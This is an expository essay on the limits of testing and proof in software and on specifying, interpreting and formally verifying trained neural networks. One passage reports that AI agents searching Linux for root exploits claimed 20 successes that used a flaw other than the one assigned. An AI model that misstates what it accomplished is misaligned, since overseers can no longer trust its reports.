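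### Parnas on the gaps between tests

Most teams test their software instead of proving it correct. Parnas argued that tests provide much less assurance about software than about other engineering products. He made this argument when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned system to stop nuclear missiles.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, compares software with other engineered products. Continuous functions describe some of these products, so a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output. If a beam sags by 2 mm under one tonne and 4 mm under two tonnes, an engineer can expect it to sag by about 3 mm under 1.5 tonnes. Some older products, such as simple switching circuits, have separate states, but few enough that engineers can test them all. Computer chips have vast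 numbers of states, but they consist largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has too many states to test them all and little repetition, and a small change in its input can cause a large change in its output. Parnas thought better technology would not remove this difference.

A short function from the slides of Bushnell (2011) shows such a jump. It returns 0 if x is negative and the cosine of x otherwise. Tests at −1 and 1 give 0 and about 0.54, so a tester who assumed smooth behaviour would expect about 0.27 at 0, where the actual value is 1. The slides also describe how computers on F-22 fighter jets crashed in February 2007 when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The slides represent the fault as a test of whether the longitude has changed by more than one degree. An aircraft that moves from 179.9° to −179.9° has travelled 0.2°,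 but subtracting the two longitudes gives a change of 359.8°.

Parnas saw two partial remedies. Programmers can build software from small modules and analyse each one completely, though people still fail to foresee what happens when the modules interact. They can also use logic instead of continuous mathematics. In 1985 he had seen proofs only for programs well under 500 lines long, but seL4, a longer program, has since been verified. A proof based on invariants also avoids the problem of untested states.

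Parnas's other objection to proof, that it requires a specification, has held up better. Nobody had a specification for the missile shield or knew enough about the enemy's weapons to write one. In 1977, two US Navy laboratories had asked Parnas to rebuild a real-time program using precise specifications. The project should have taken two to four years and was still running in 1985. It showed that people can write complete and precise requirements, but that deciding what to require is hard, and engineers often can't decide until they have a working version to try. He wrote that programmers ordinarily test and correct their programs, and managers release them when new errors turn up slowly enough.

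Neural networks also have the problem of untested inputs. A typical network's scores for a photograph change continuously with the pixels, so they do not jump as Bushnell's function does, but they can still rise steeply between two tested points. The label changes abruptly when a different score becomes the highest. Continuity helps a tester only if there is also a limit on how fast the scores can change.

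### Smith on the program, the model and the world

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) accepts for the sake of argument that people could prove large programs correct, and asks what they would then know. The paper opens with a false alarm. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up a reflection from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York.

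In Smith's account, a program's designer first forms a model of the part of the world that matters. The designer of a system for giving drugs, for example, might include the patient's weight but not their taste in music. Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be useless. The designer then writes both the specification and the program in terms of the model. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not that the model fits the world, and Smith said that no theory of that relationship existed. The program still acts on the world, where things the model omits can matter.

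He therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness. A proof would not have prevented the alarm at Thule, because people who hadn't thought of the moon would have left it out of the specification. A simulation would have had the same gap, since it would have been based on the same kind of model.

Smith gives a smaller example in which the specification fails even within mathematics. A program must split a number C into factors A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is no use to someone who expected 2 and 7. Adding a rule that neither A nor B may be 1 still allows the program to return −1 and −14.

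Specifications of physical things leave out even more. A buyer might ask for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic metre. A cold plastic bag might meet those conditions, and so might a machine that throws objects across the room whenever someone opens the door. But a good refrigerator fails the temperature condition if its owner puts a running toaster inside. Smith concluded that nobody can write down everything they want, and that human readers fill the gaps with common sense.

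The crash fixed in 2026 fits Klein's account, since the seL4 team's model of the machine left out the details of the cache. Klein had also anticipated a cynic's complaint that a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. He agreed that a proof can't guarantee the behaviour users expect, but replied that whole classes of bugs are gone and that the abstract specification is easier to reason about than the C code and a third of its size when both are written in the same notation. The seL4 developers still test verified code, partly to find out whether the specification matches their intentions.

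Smith is right about what a proof establishes, but his argument applies equally to bridges, which engineers also design from partial models. In practice, it matters how much the model omits and whether anyone knows what is missing. A model for a sorting routine omits very little, while one for a missile-warning system may omit something as important as radar reflections from the moon.

### Specifications that nobody wrote down

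Programmers rarely have a complete specification to consult, yet they often agree that something is a bug. The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines, about 4,000 times as many as the verified part of seL4, and no complete specification. In October 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to search it for flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents built working attacks using 948 distinct flaws, by OpenAI's own count, and each attack gave an ordinary user administrator powers. Maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws in the main version of Linux by the end of the ten-day exercise.

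Such a flaw is a bug because it breaks the rule that an ordinary user must not gain the administrator's powers without permission. Classifying it doesn't require a specification of the whole kernel. A machine can also check whether an attack succeeded by testing whether the user has those powers afterwards.

OpenAI's instructions to its own agents had a gap of the kind Smith described. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 of those attacks used a different flaw from the one assigned. The researchers recognised this as a failure once they saw it, tightened the rules and added an independent check. Likewise, anyone who sees the answer 1 and 14 in Smith's factoring example can explain what is wrong and add the missing condition.

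Engineers usually carry many of the requirements in their heads and can state the relevant one when a case comes up, which is a reasonable reply to the complaint that real software has no specifications. But they often state the requirement only after the program has failed, which was early enough at Thule only because people checked the alarm. They may also disagree. In Smith's account, the public wants peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four. The program may do exactly what the technician intended and still not do what the public wanted. A few cases also can't establish how often engineers would agree.

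Ordinary software differs less from learned components than textbook sorting algorithms suggest. Like learned components, Linux lacks a complete specification, and its developers learn a great deal from testing and use. People can also judge many of a network's outputs without a written rule. For example, anyone can see that a photograph of a bear does not show a dog.

The larger difference is that programmers can correct and check ordinary code more directly than a learned component. When the seL4 team found a test for zero that should have been a test for 255, they could correct that one test, and the correction applied to every later run. The Linux rule about administrators concerns users and permissions, which the kernel stores explicitly, so a programmer can turn at least part of the rule into an assertion. An image classifier has no variable that records whether a photograph really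 shows a dog, and when it gets the answer wrong, no single weight is the mistake.

Some of this difficulty comes from the task rather than from training. People wrote the Thule radar system by hand, and "a missile is approaching" was not a simple condition on radar signals there either. But a hand-written radar program can contain a routine that sorts signals by time, and that routine can have a complete contract even if nobody can write one for the whole system.

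## Why does a trained network come without a readable contract?

The radar program's sorting routine can have a complete contract because "in order" has a definition and people can follow the code. Three things can prevent a trained network from having such a contract. The concept it has to recognise may have no known definition, so nobody can write the postcondition. Training lowers the average error on sample inputs but doesn't determine what the network does with all other inputs. The weights are unnamed numbers, so reading them doesn't show what a given step of the calculation represents. Each of these problems can occur without the others, though people often group them together by calling networks black boxes.

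Comparing hand-written code with a trained network on two tasks separates the missing definition from the unreadable weights:

| Task | People can read the implementation | People can't read the implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing whole numbers (has a behavioural specification) | Hoare's subtraction program | A network trained on worked divisions |
| Detecting pedestrians (has none) | A rule that reports any warm, upright shape between one and two metres tall | A network trained on labelled photographs |

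The division network has to meet the same postcondition as Hoare's program, x = r + y·q and r < y, so a short program can check its answers without anyone reading the weights. For 17 divided by 5, the checker would accept "3, remainder 2", because 2 + 5·3 = 17 and 2 < 5, and reject "3, remainder 3". By contrast, anyone who reads the hand-written pedestrian rule can see that it will report a parking meter warmed by the sun and miss a small child. But nobody can prove the rule correct, because nobody has defined what it should report.

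Whether a network was trained on samples is a separate issue from whether its weights are readable. A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible inputs. Engineers can run them all and confirm that every answer is correct, but the weights are still unreadable.

### Writing a postcondition for "pedestrian"

Rahimi (2019), in *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, gives the pedestrian as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. Suppose the detector receives a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, which is a list of three million brightness values, and has to answer yes or no. The postcondition has to state when "yes" is the right answer:

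| Answer "yes" exactly if … | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| the picture contains a pedestrian | This repeats the word and gives no condition on the three million numbers |
| the picture shows a head above a body above two legs | It excludes a person in a long coat and includes a shop mannequin |
| a person was on foot in front of the camera | A person and a life-size poster can produce the same picture |
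| at least nine out of ten people who look at the picture say "pedestrian" | A program can't work this out for a new picture |

The sorting specification avoided the first problem because "in order" can be defined by comparing neighbouring numbers. No one knows how to define "pedestrian" in such simple terms. A specification could describe a pedestrian's shape and add exceptions for coats, wheelchairs and mannequins, but each exception would need its own definition.

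The version about the person in front of the camera is the closest to what a driver wants. Someone standing in the street could usually check it, although people would disagree about a cyclist who is just getting off. But it requires "yes" for the person and "no" for the poster. If both scenes produce the same pixel values, no program that sees only the picture can meet this specification, which makes it infeasible in Meyer and Weber's sense. A precondition could exclude ambiguous pictures, but it would need a definition of "ambiguous".

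Asking ten people whether a picture shows a pedestrian gives a definite answer for any picture they have seen, and training labels often come from people in much this way. But this method only settles the answer for a sample of pictures, and a contract has to cover every input. It also makes "no" the correct answer when there is a pedestrian in the fog whom none of the ten people spotted.

Rahimi proposed extracting a generally accepted benchmark for such concepts and using it to find gaps in the dataset and the trained model. The benchmark could reveal, for example, that a dataset contains no wheelchair users, without defining what a pedestrian is. People can also write conditions that every acceptable detector must meet, such as giving the same answer for a picture and its mirror image, but a detector that always answers "no" also meets that condition.

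### What training constrains

Even if a complete definition exists, training doesn't impose it. Hoare's postcondition has to hold for every input the precondition allows, but the average loss L(w) is a single number computed from n examples. A network with a loss of 10 on one example and zero on 999 others has the same average loss, 0.01, as a network with a loss of 0.01 on all 1,000. Inputs outside the n examples don't appear in the formula.

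Engineers therefore also test the network on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but weren't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract about the model's average performance on future data from that source. This is useful, but a caller can't rely on it for one particular picture, and it no longer applies if the pictures start coming from a different camera.

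D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine this difference but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day with β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also with β = 0.7 and D = 2. In a town of 100,000 people, the first pair predicts a peak of about 30,000 people infected at once, and the second about 4,500.

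In the paper's simulation, fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The predicted peak depended on the search's starting value of D. Both parameters have a plain meaning, so anyone can read the model, and the problem comes from the data alone.

The specification of MIT's list-searching function was also underdetermined, but its author had declared every permitted answer acceptable, and a programmer chose between them. In training, the choice can depend on a random number, and some of the possible models may be unacceptable to their users because the loss measures only part of what those users need.

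### Fifty networks with the same score

To find out how much this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times. They changed only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, varying only the last stage of its training. After confirming that the held-out scores were nearly equal, they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular requirement. The standard deviations below, in percentage points, show how far the copies typically lay from their average:

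| Photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

All the ResNet copies did badly on pixelated photographs. Their results also varied far more on these pictures than on the standard test, which is a separate problem, and the standard score gave almost no indication of which copy would do better. On the photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, two copies disagreed about half the time, up from about a quarter on standard photographs of the same kinds of object.

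The same method gave mixed results for medical images. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training. This difference was unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test, though there were only 287 such images. For a model of skin conditions, chance could explain most of the extra variation between skin types.

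For a language task, the team produced 100 versions of the model BERT that could work out which person a pronoun refers to, with accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team also measured how closely each version's associations between jobs and gender matched US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on job stereotypes much more than others with nearly the same accuracy.

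A misleading dataset causes a different failure from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict the label in that data, so a network with a good score would tend to use it whatever the random seed. With underspecification, the data are compatible with both a good model and a bad one, and the score doesn't show which is which.

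Jordan (2023) made the finding more precise in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the standard test. He then split the test pictures into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were, on average, only 0.02% better than the other runs on the other half. Nearly all of the difference was luck with particular pictures, and the networks were about equally good. He also found that this does not hold when the test data come from a different source than the training data, which is consistent with the stress-test results.

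But equally good networks made different mistakes. One test picture received the right label in 36.2% of Jordan's runs and another in 60.7%. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) draws the same distinction for language models, where two training runs can have equal accuracy and disagree on individual answers. A team that retrains a model can therefore keep a promise about its average accuracy, but often not about its answer to a given input.

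The pattern also appears in recent speech recognition research. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model six times to 460 hours of audiobooks, each time with a different seed. The percentage of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from another source. The version that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. More data, and more varied data, helped. The seed affected differences between groups of speakers more than the level of audio compression did in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only 6 of 30 with 960 hours. Ginjala and colleagues tested only one family of models, in English, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

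### The dataset as source code

In his essay *Software 2.0*, Andrej Karpathy argues that people do write trained networks, but in another language. In ordinary programming, a person works line by line to pick out one point in the space of programs. With a neural network, a person uses a dataset to specify the desired behaviour and an architecture to mark out a region of the space, which training then searches. He therefore regards the dataset and the architecture as the source code, and training as the compiler that turns them into the finished program, the weights. A programmer fixes a mistake by adding labelled examples of the difficult case and training again.

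The comparison describes well what many teams do all day, which is to collect, correct and extend datasets. It also brings out an advantage of networks. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations for every input, so it always finishes, and the separate termination proof that Hoare's division program needed is unnecessary. (The program that runs a language model does contain a loop, with one pass for each token.)

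But comparing training to compilation doesn't explain how a network's behaviour is specified. Two correct compilers may translate a program into different machine instructions, but both translations must do what the language definition says the program does. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on one dataset, and the networks disagreed on about half of the pictures in one of their tests. None of the networks was a wrong translation of the dataset, because the dataset didn't specify what to do with those pictures.

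A dataset determines at most the answers to its own examples, so in Meyer and Weber's terms, Pre contains only those examples. A program that stores them all and answers "no" to everything else would meet the specification, much as the empty list met half of the sorting specification. This program would fail the held-out test, but that test just adds more examples.

Correcting a dataset can also have wider effects than correcting code. When the seL4 team corrected a single wrong test, the rest of the code stayed as it was. If a team adds photographs of wheelchair users to a dataset and retrains, every weight can change, and so can the answers for unrelated pictures. In Jordan's runs, some answers changed even though the dataset stayed the same. A closer comparison for the dataset would be a set of tests that an automatic search tries to pass. With a language model, the user's written request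 also specifies part of the task, though it usually leaves some requirements unstated.

In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy concedes that it is very hard to tell how large networks work, and that they can fail silently by adopting biases from their data. He expected that many fields would have to choose between a 90% accurate model that people understand and a 99% accurate one that they don't. The more accurate model is often the sensible choice, but 99% is its average accuracy, which may not hold for a particular kind of input.

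### How a branch disappears into arithmetic

The proofs of ordinary programs relied on the tests that control branches. A network has branches too, but they are hard to recognise. The following statement computes the distance between two numbers:

```
if x1 > x2 then y := x1 − x2 else y := x2 − x1
```

A network can do the same with two units. Each applies the function that replaces negative values with zero, which engineers call ReLU:

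y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| x₁ | x₂ | First unit | Second unit | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The computer evaluates both units for every input, without branching. The only trace of the comparison between x₁ and x₂ is which unit outputs a number above zero. The weights are 1 and −1 for the first unit, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the final sum. Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight changes the first term to 0.5 · ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) but leaves y the same for every input. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore compute this function, and an individual weight, such as 2, has no meaning by itself.

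Each unit is either on (above zero) or off, so n such units can form up to 2ⁿ patterns. In the example, only three of the four patterns occur, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. The number of inputs can also limit the patterns. Twenty units in one layer that receive only two numbers can divide the plane into at most 211 regions, each with its own pattern. If they receive 20 or more numbers, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible, and a photograph supplies millions of numbers.

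As long as the pattern stays the same, the network is a formula that multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. In principle, someone could write out the network as a giant if-statement with one formula for each pattern. Its length alone wouldn't rule out a proof, because a proof about a series of ordinary conditionals needn't follow every path if someone can state what is true after each conditional.

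Nobody knows what assertions to state about a trained network. A unit might be on when 0.31 times the brightness of one pixel, minus 0.07 times that of another, and so on through thousands of terms, exceeds 0.4. This condition is exact, and a proof may use it, but it doesn't suggest anything about people or roads that could serve as the next assertion.

### A compiled program that never had source code

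Programmers know a similar problem from ordinary software. They write source code with names such as "count" and "customer", and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long series of numerical instructions in which the names are usually gone. People who have only the binary can sometimes work out what it does, which is called reverse engineering. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an essay from 2022, proposes treating networks in the same way and lists what corresponds to what:

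| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Outputs of the units for the current input |
| Variable | A unit, or a combination of units |

In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) pointed out that engineers go straight from a training objective to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. A reverse engineer who studies a binary is recovering something that a person once wrote and understood, but there may never have been a person who wrote and understood what a network does.

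In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) illustrated what is missing with a slide of code in which variables such as "is_dog", "is_wheel" and "is_car" were each set to three question marks. His essay makes the same point with the statement y = x + 5, which a reader cannot interpret without knowing what x and y stand for. If researchers can find out what the units stand for, they can read the weights between them and do not have to try every input. The weights, like the text of a program, are a finite description of the network's behaviour.

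This has worked for parts of some networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers found units that respond to curves and understood one group of them well enough to rewrite it by hand. They also found a unit that responds to cars. Its weights make sense once we know that they connect it to a unit for windows in the upper part of the picture and a unit for wheels in the lower part.

But many units respond to several unrelated things. Olah thought this happens because a network can represent more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping combinations of units. In small experimental networks, researchers have seen five features share two dimensions, which works if the features seldom occur together. Olah considered this overlap the main obstacle to reading networks, because a feature hidden in such a combination could cause unforeseen behaviour. He also guessed that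 any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about it, though he saw no reason to think it impossible.

In January 2025, 29 researchers reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025). They report that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities that training produces, and that networks don't divide naturally into the parts engineers build them from, whether single units or the larger components of language models. They saw hopeful signs but thought the field had considerable work to do before meeting most of its goals, which include predicting what a model will do in a new situation. Most models in use in late 2026 are newer than this review, so it can't establish how much of them people can interpret.

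One example in the review shows what a full reading might look like. A small network had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Most people would add the two numbers and subtract the size of the clock if the result is too large. Researchers later worked out that the network used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. The task had an exact specification from the start, and the implementation became readable after a lot of work, but a programmer would have been unlikely to write it that way.

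Reading the weights would help less with the pedestrian detector. Researchers might find that it responds to upright shapes with something like a face near the top. Knowing what it computes would help them find faults, but they would still have no definition of a pedestrian to compare it with. Even where a definition exists, turning a description of what a network computes into a proof that it meets the definition takes further work.

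### What types and contracts do cover

A system that contains a network also contains a lot of ordinary code, and most of the methods for ordinary code apply to that part. For example, programs hold a network's numbers in tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions, and a tensor's shape works like a type. Suppose a layer takes pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and gives ten scores. Its weights form a 784 by 10 table. For a batch of 32 pictures, the program multiplies a 32 by 784 table by the weights and gets a 32 by 10 table. If someone crops the pictures to 27 by 28 pixels, each has only 756 numbers, so the shapes don't fit and a checker can report the mistake.

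*DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a paper on repairing deep-learning programs, cites a study in which programs written by language models often contained mismatched tensor shapes and calls to library functions that don't exist. But correct shapes guarantee little about a network's behaviour. A network has the same shapes before training, when its weights are random, as it has afterwards, so the type checker accepts both versions.

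The training program can also have contracts. In *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs*, Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) added them to Keras, a widely used library for building networks. Their opening example is a program that should learn to recognise handwritten digits but has three mistakes: an unsuitable function in the last layer, the wrong loss function, and unscaled brightness values. It runs without an error message and reaches 9.78% accuracy on its own training data, about the same as guessing among ten digits. A correct version reaches about 99%.

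Ordinary preconditions would miss some of these mistakes because they check one call at a time. The right loss function, for example, depends on the last layer, which the programmer created in an earlier call. The team's tool, DL Contract, therefore lets a condition refer to the whole model, the data and the course of training. One precondition of the training routine is that the largest and smallest input values differ by no more than 2. If they differ by more, the programmer gets a message to divide the data by 255. One postcondition checks for overfitting, in which a network gets better on its training examples and worse on others. This condition fails if the loss on the other examples rises from one round of training to the next while the training loss doesn't.

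With 15 such contracts, the tool detected the bugs in 259 of 272 faulty programs, or 95%. It also flagged 18 of 257 correct programs, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. For instance, a single unlucky round would be enough to break the overfitting condition. Checking made the programs about 15% slower, and the library's users don't have to write any contracts themselves. The faulty programs came from collections that earlier researchers had assembled to test bug detectors, so the detection rate for new kinds of mistake could well be lower. All 15 contracts concern how someone builds and trains a network, not which digit it should recognise, so a program can satisfy them all and still produce a network that reads some sevens as ones.

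The numerical kernels, further down, are small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying tables of numbers on a particular chip. They are unrelated to operating-system kernels like seL4. People know exactly which mathematical result they want from a numerical kernel, but computers round their numbers, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. In a common 32-bit format, calculating 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because rounding the first sum loses the 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

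In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) collects evidence of how much such details matter. One study he cites ran 87,840 network models on five kinds of chip. Outputs matched those from an Nvidia chip for 99.8% of the models on an AMD chip but for only 85.9% on an Apple chip. About 1,700 attempts to read past the end of a table caused errors on the Nvidia and Intel chips but caused none on the AMD chip. In another study, researchers changed only the type and number of chips and how many requests ran together. A language model's outputs diverged on 96.6% of test questions when it calculated in a common 16-bit format, and on 2.2% when it used 32 bits.

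When two chips disagree, usually no document establishes which one is wrong. Veit proposes kernel contracts that state a precondition, a more precise reference calculation, and the largest permitted difference from it. He treats accuracy and repeatability as separate promises, since a kernel may be accurate enough and still give slightly different results each time it runs. Making one widely used kernel fully repeatable slowed part of its work by up to 37.9%. He also warns against setting the permitted difference by measuring an existing kernel, because that kernel would then pass automatically, like a program that serves as its own specification. The proposal comes from a single author and relies on random test inputs instead of proof. Still, a kernel contract is possible because multiplication, unlike "pedestrian", has a definition.

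## What can be proved about a trained network?

A kernel contract covers one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Researchers have also proved statements about whole trained networks. They treat the finished weights as constants, which makes the network a fixed function f, and choose a condition Φ on its input and a condition Ψ on its output. The verification problem is to decide whether

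for every input x: if Φ(x) is true, then Ψ(f(x)) is true.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the two conditions a precondition and a postcondition. The statement amounts to the Hoare triple {Φ} y := f(x) {Ψ}, which treats the whole network as a single assignment. Hoare's assignment rule only turns the triple back into the statement above, so that statement still has to be proved.

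Nobody knows what to assert between the layers, so a program called a verifier has to find the proof without human help. It searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies Φ but whose output violates Ψ. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that satisfies Φ, including untested ones. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. The verifier may also run out of time without an answer.

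Φ and Ψ need to describe only part of what the network should do. A proof can establish that a pedestrian detector never makes one particular kind of mistake, even though nobody has defined "pedestrian". The value of such a proof depends on which conditions people can write.

### A bound worked by hand

The two-unit network that computes the distance between two numbers, with its branch hidden in arithmetic, is small enough to verify on paper:

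y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let Φ be the condition that both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let Ψ be y ≤ 1.5. The property is true, because two such numbers are at most 1 apart. But a verifier is given only the weights, not the fact that the network computes a distance.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest at 0 − 1 = −1 and highest at 1 − 0 = 1, so after ReLU the range is 0 to 1. The second unit has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 1.5. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to be 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it computes each unit's range separately, even though both units receive the same x₁.

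Linear relaxation does keep track of it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the formula. If a unit's input z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two units gives

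y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, and the result proves y ≤ 1.5. The method is a relaxation because it replaces the exact function with looser limits that are easier to calculate with.

Splitting the problem into cases also works. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₂ − x₁ is at most 0, so the second unit outputs 0, the first outputs at most 1, and y ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so again y ≤ 1. These cases cover every input, and interval arithmetic is precise enough to prove the bound in each. Hoare's rule for conditionals also handles each branch separately, but here the verifier has to reintroduce the branch.

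Some properties need a split even after linear relaxation. The distance between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum, so y ≤ x₁ + x₂ is true. But the relaxation gives only y ≤ 1, while the property requires y ≤ 0 when both inputs are 0. A verifier would report (0, 0) as a possible counterexample, which is a false alarm because the network outputs y = 0 there. After the split, y is x₁ − x₂ in the first case, which can't exceed x₁ + x₂, and the second case is similar.

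| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 1.5? | Proves y ≤ x₁ + x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | no | no |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | yes | no |
| Splitting on which input is larger | 1 | yes | yes |

The leading verifiers combine relaxation and splitting in a method called branch and bound, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The verifier tries a relaxation first. If that raises a false alarm, it chooses a unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative, and tries again on each. It continues until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. The choice of unit matters because some splits tighten the final limits much more than others.

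Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound, meaning they never prove a false property, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true one. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. Once it has fixed every unit as active or inactive, the network is a linear formula, and standard algorithms can determine whether the property holds if the property is also linear.

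### Why no known method is always fast

Proving a property of a network with n ReLU units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but a method that always found one quickly, whenever one exists, could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

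One of those problems is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which variables must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or b or not c". A ReLU network can represent the puzzle if 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The example clause is broken only when c is true and a and b are both false. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Adding the outputs of one such unit per clause gives the number of broken clauses.

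The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which would be meaningless in the puzzle. Two more units for each variable x can exclude these values by adding the penalty ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. The network needs only one hidden layer, and a verifier that determines whether any input breaks no clauses and incurs no penalty has therefore solved the puzzle.

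The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, uses networks of this kind to look for bugs in the verifiers themselves. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set contains 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without one, so the organisers know the right answers in advance.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. A network trained for a practical job may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle, but the only way to find out is to try verifying it.

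### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights.

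A network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int). Both angles are relative to the aircraft's own heading. The network returns a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns of 1.5 degrees a second and strong turns of 3, each to the left or right.

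Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the five numbers vary continuously, so any number of tests leaves gaps between them. Property 3 covers a whole region. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for a network with scores s:

if ρ ∈ R, θ ∈ A, ψ ∈ H, v_own ∈ V and v_int ∈ W, then s(clear) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

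R, A, H, V and W are intervals. "Directly ahead" becomes a narrow interval around θ = 0°, and "moving towards" becomes an interval around ψ = 180°.

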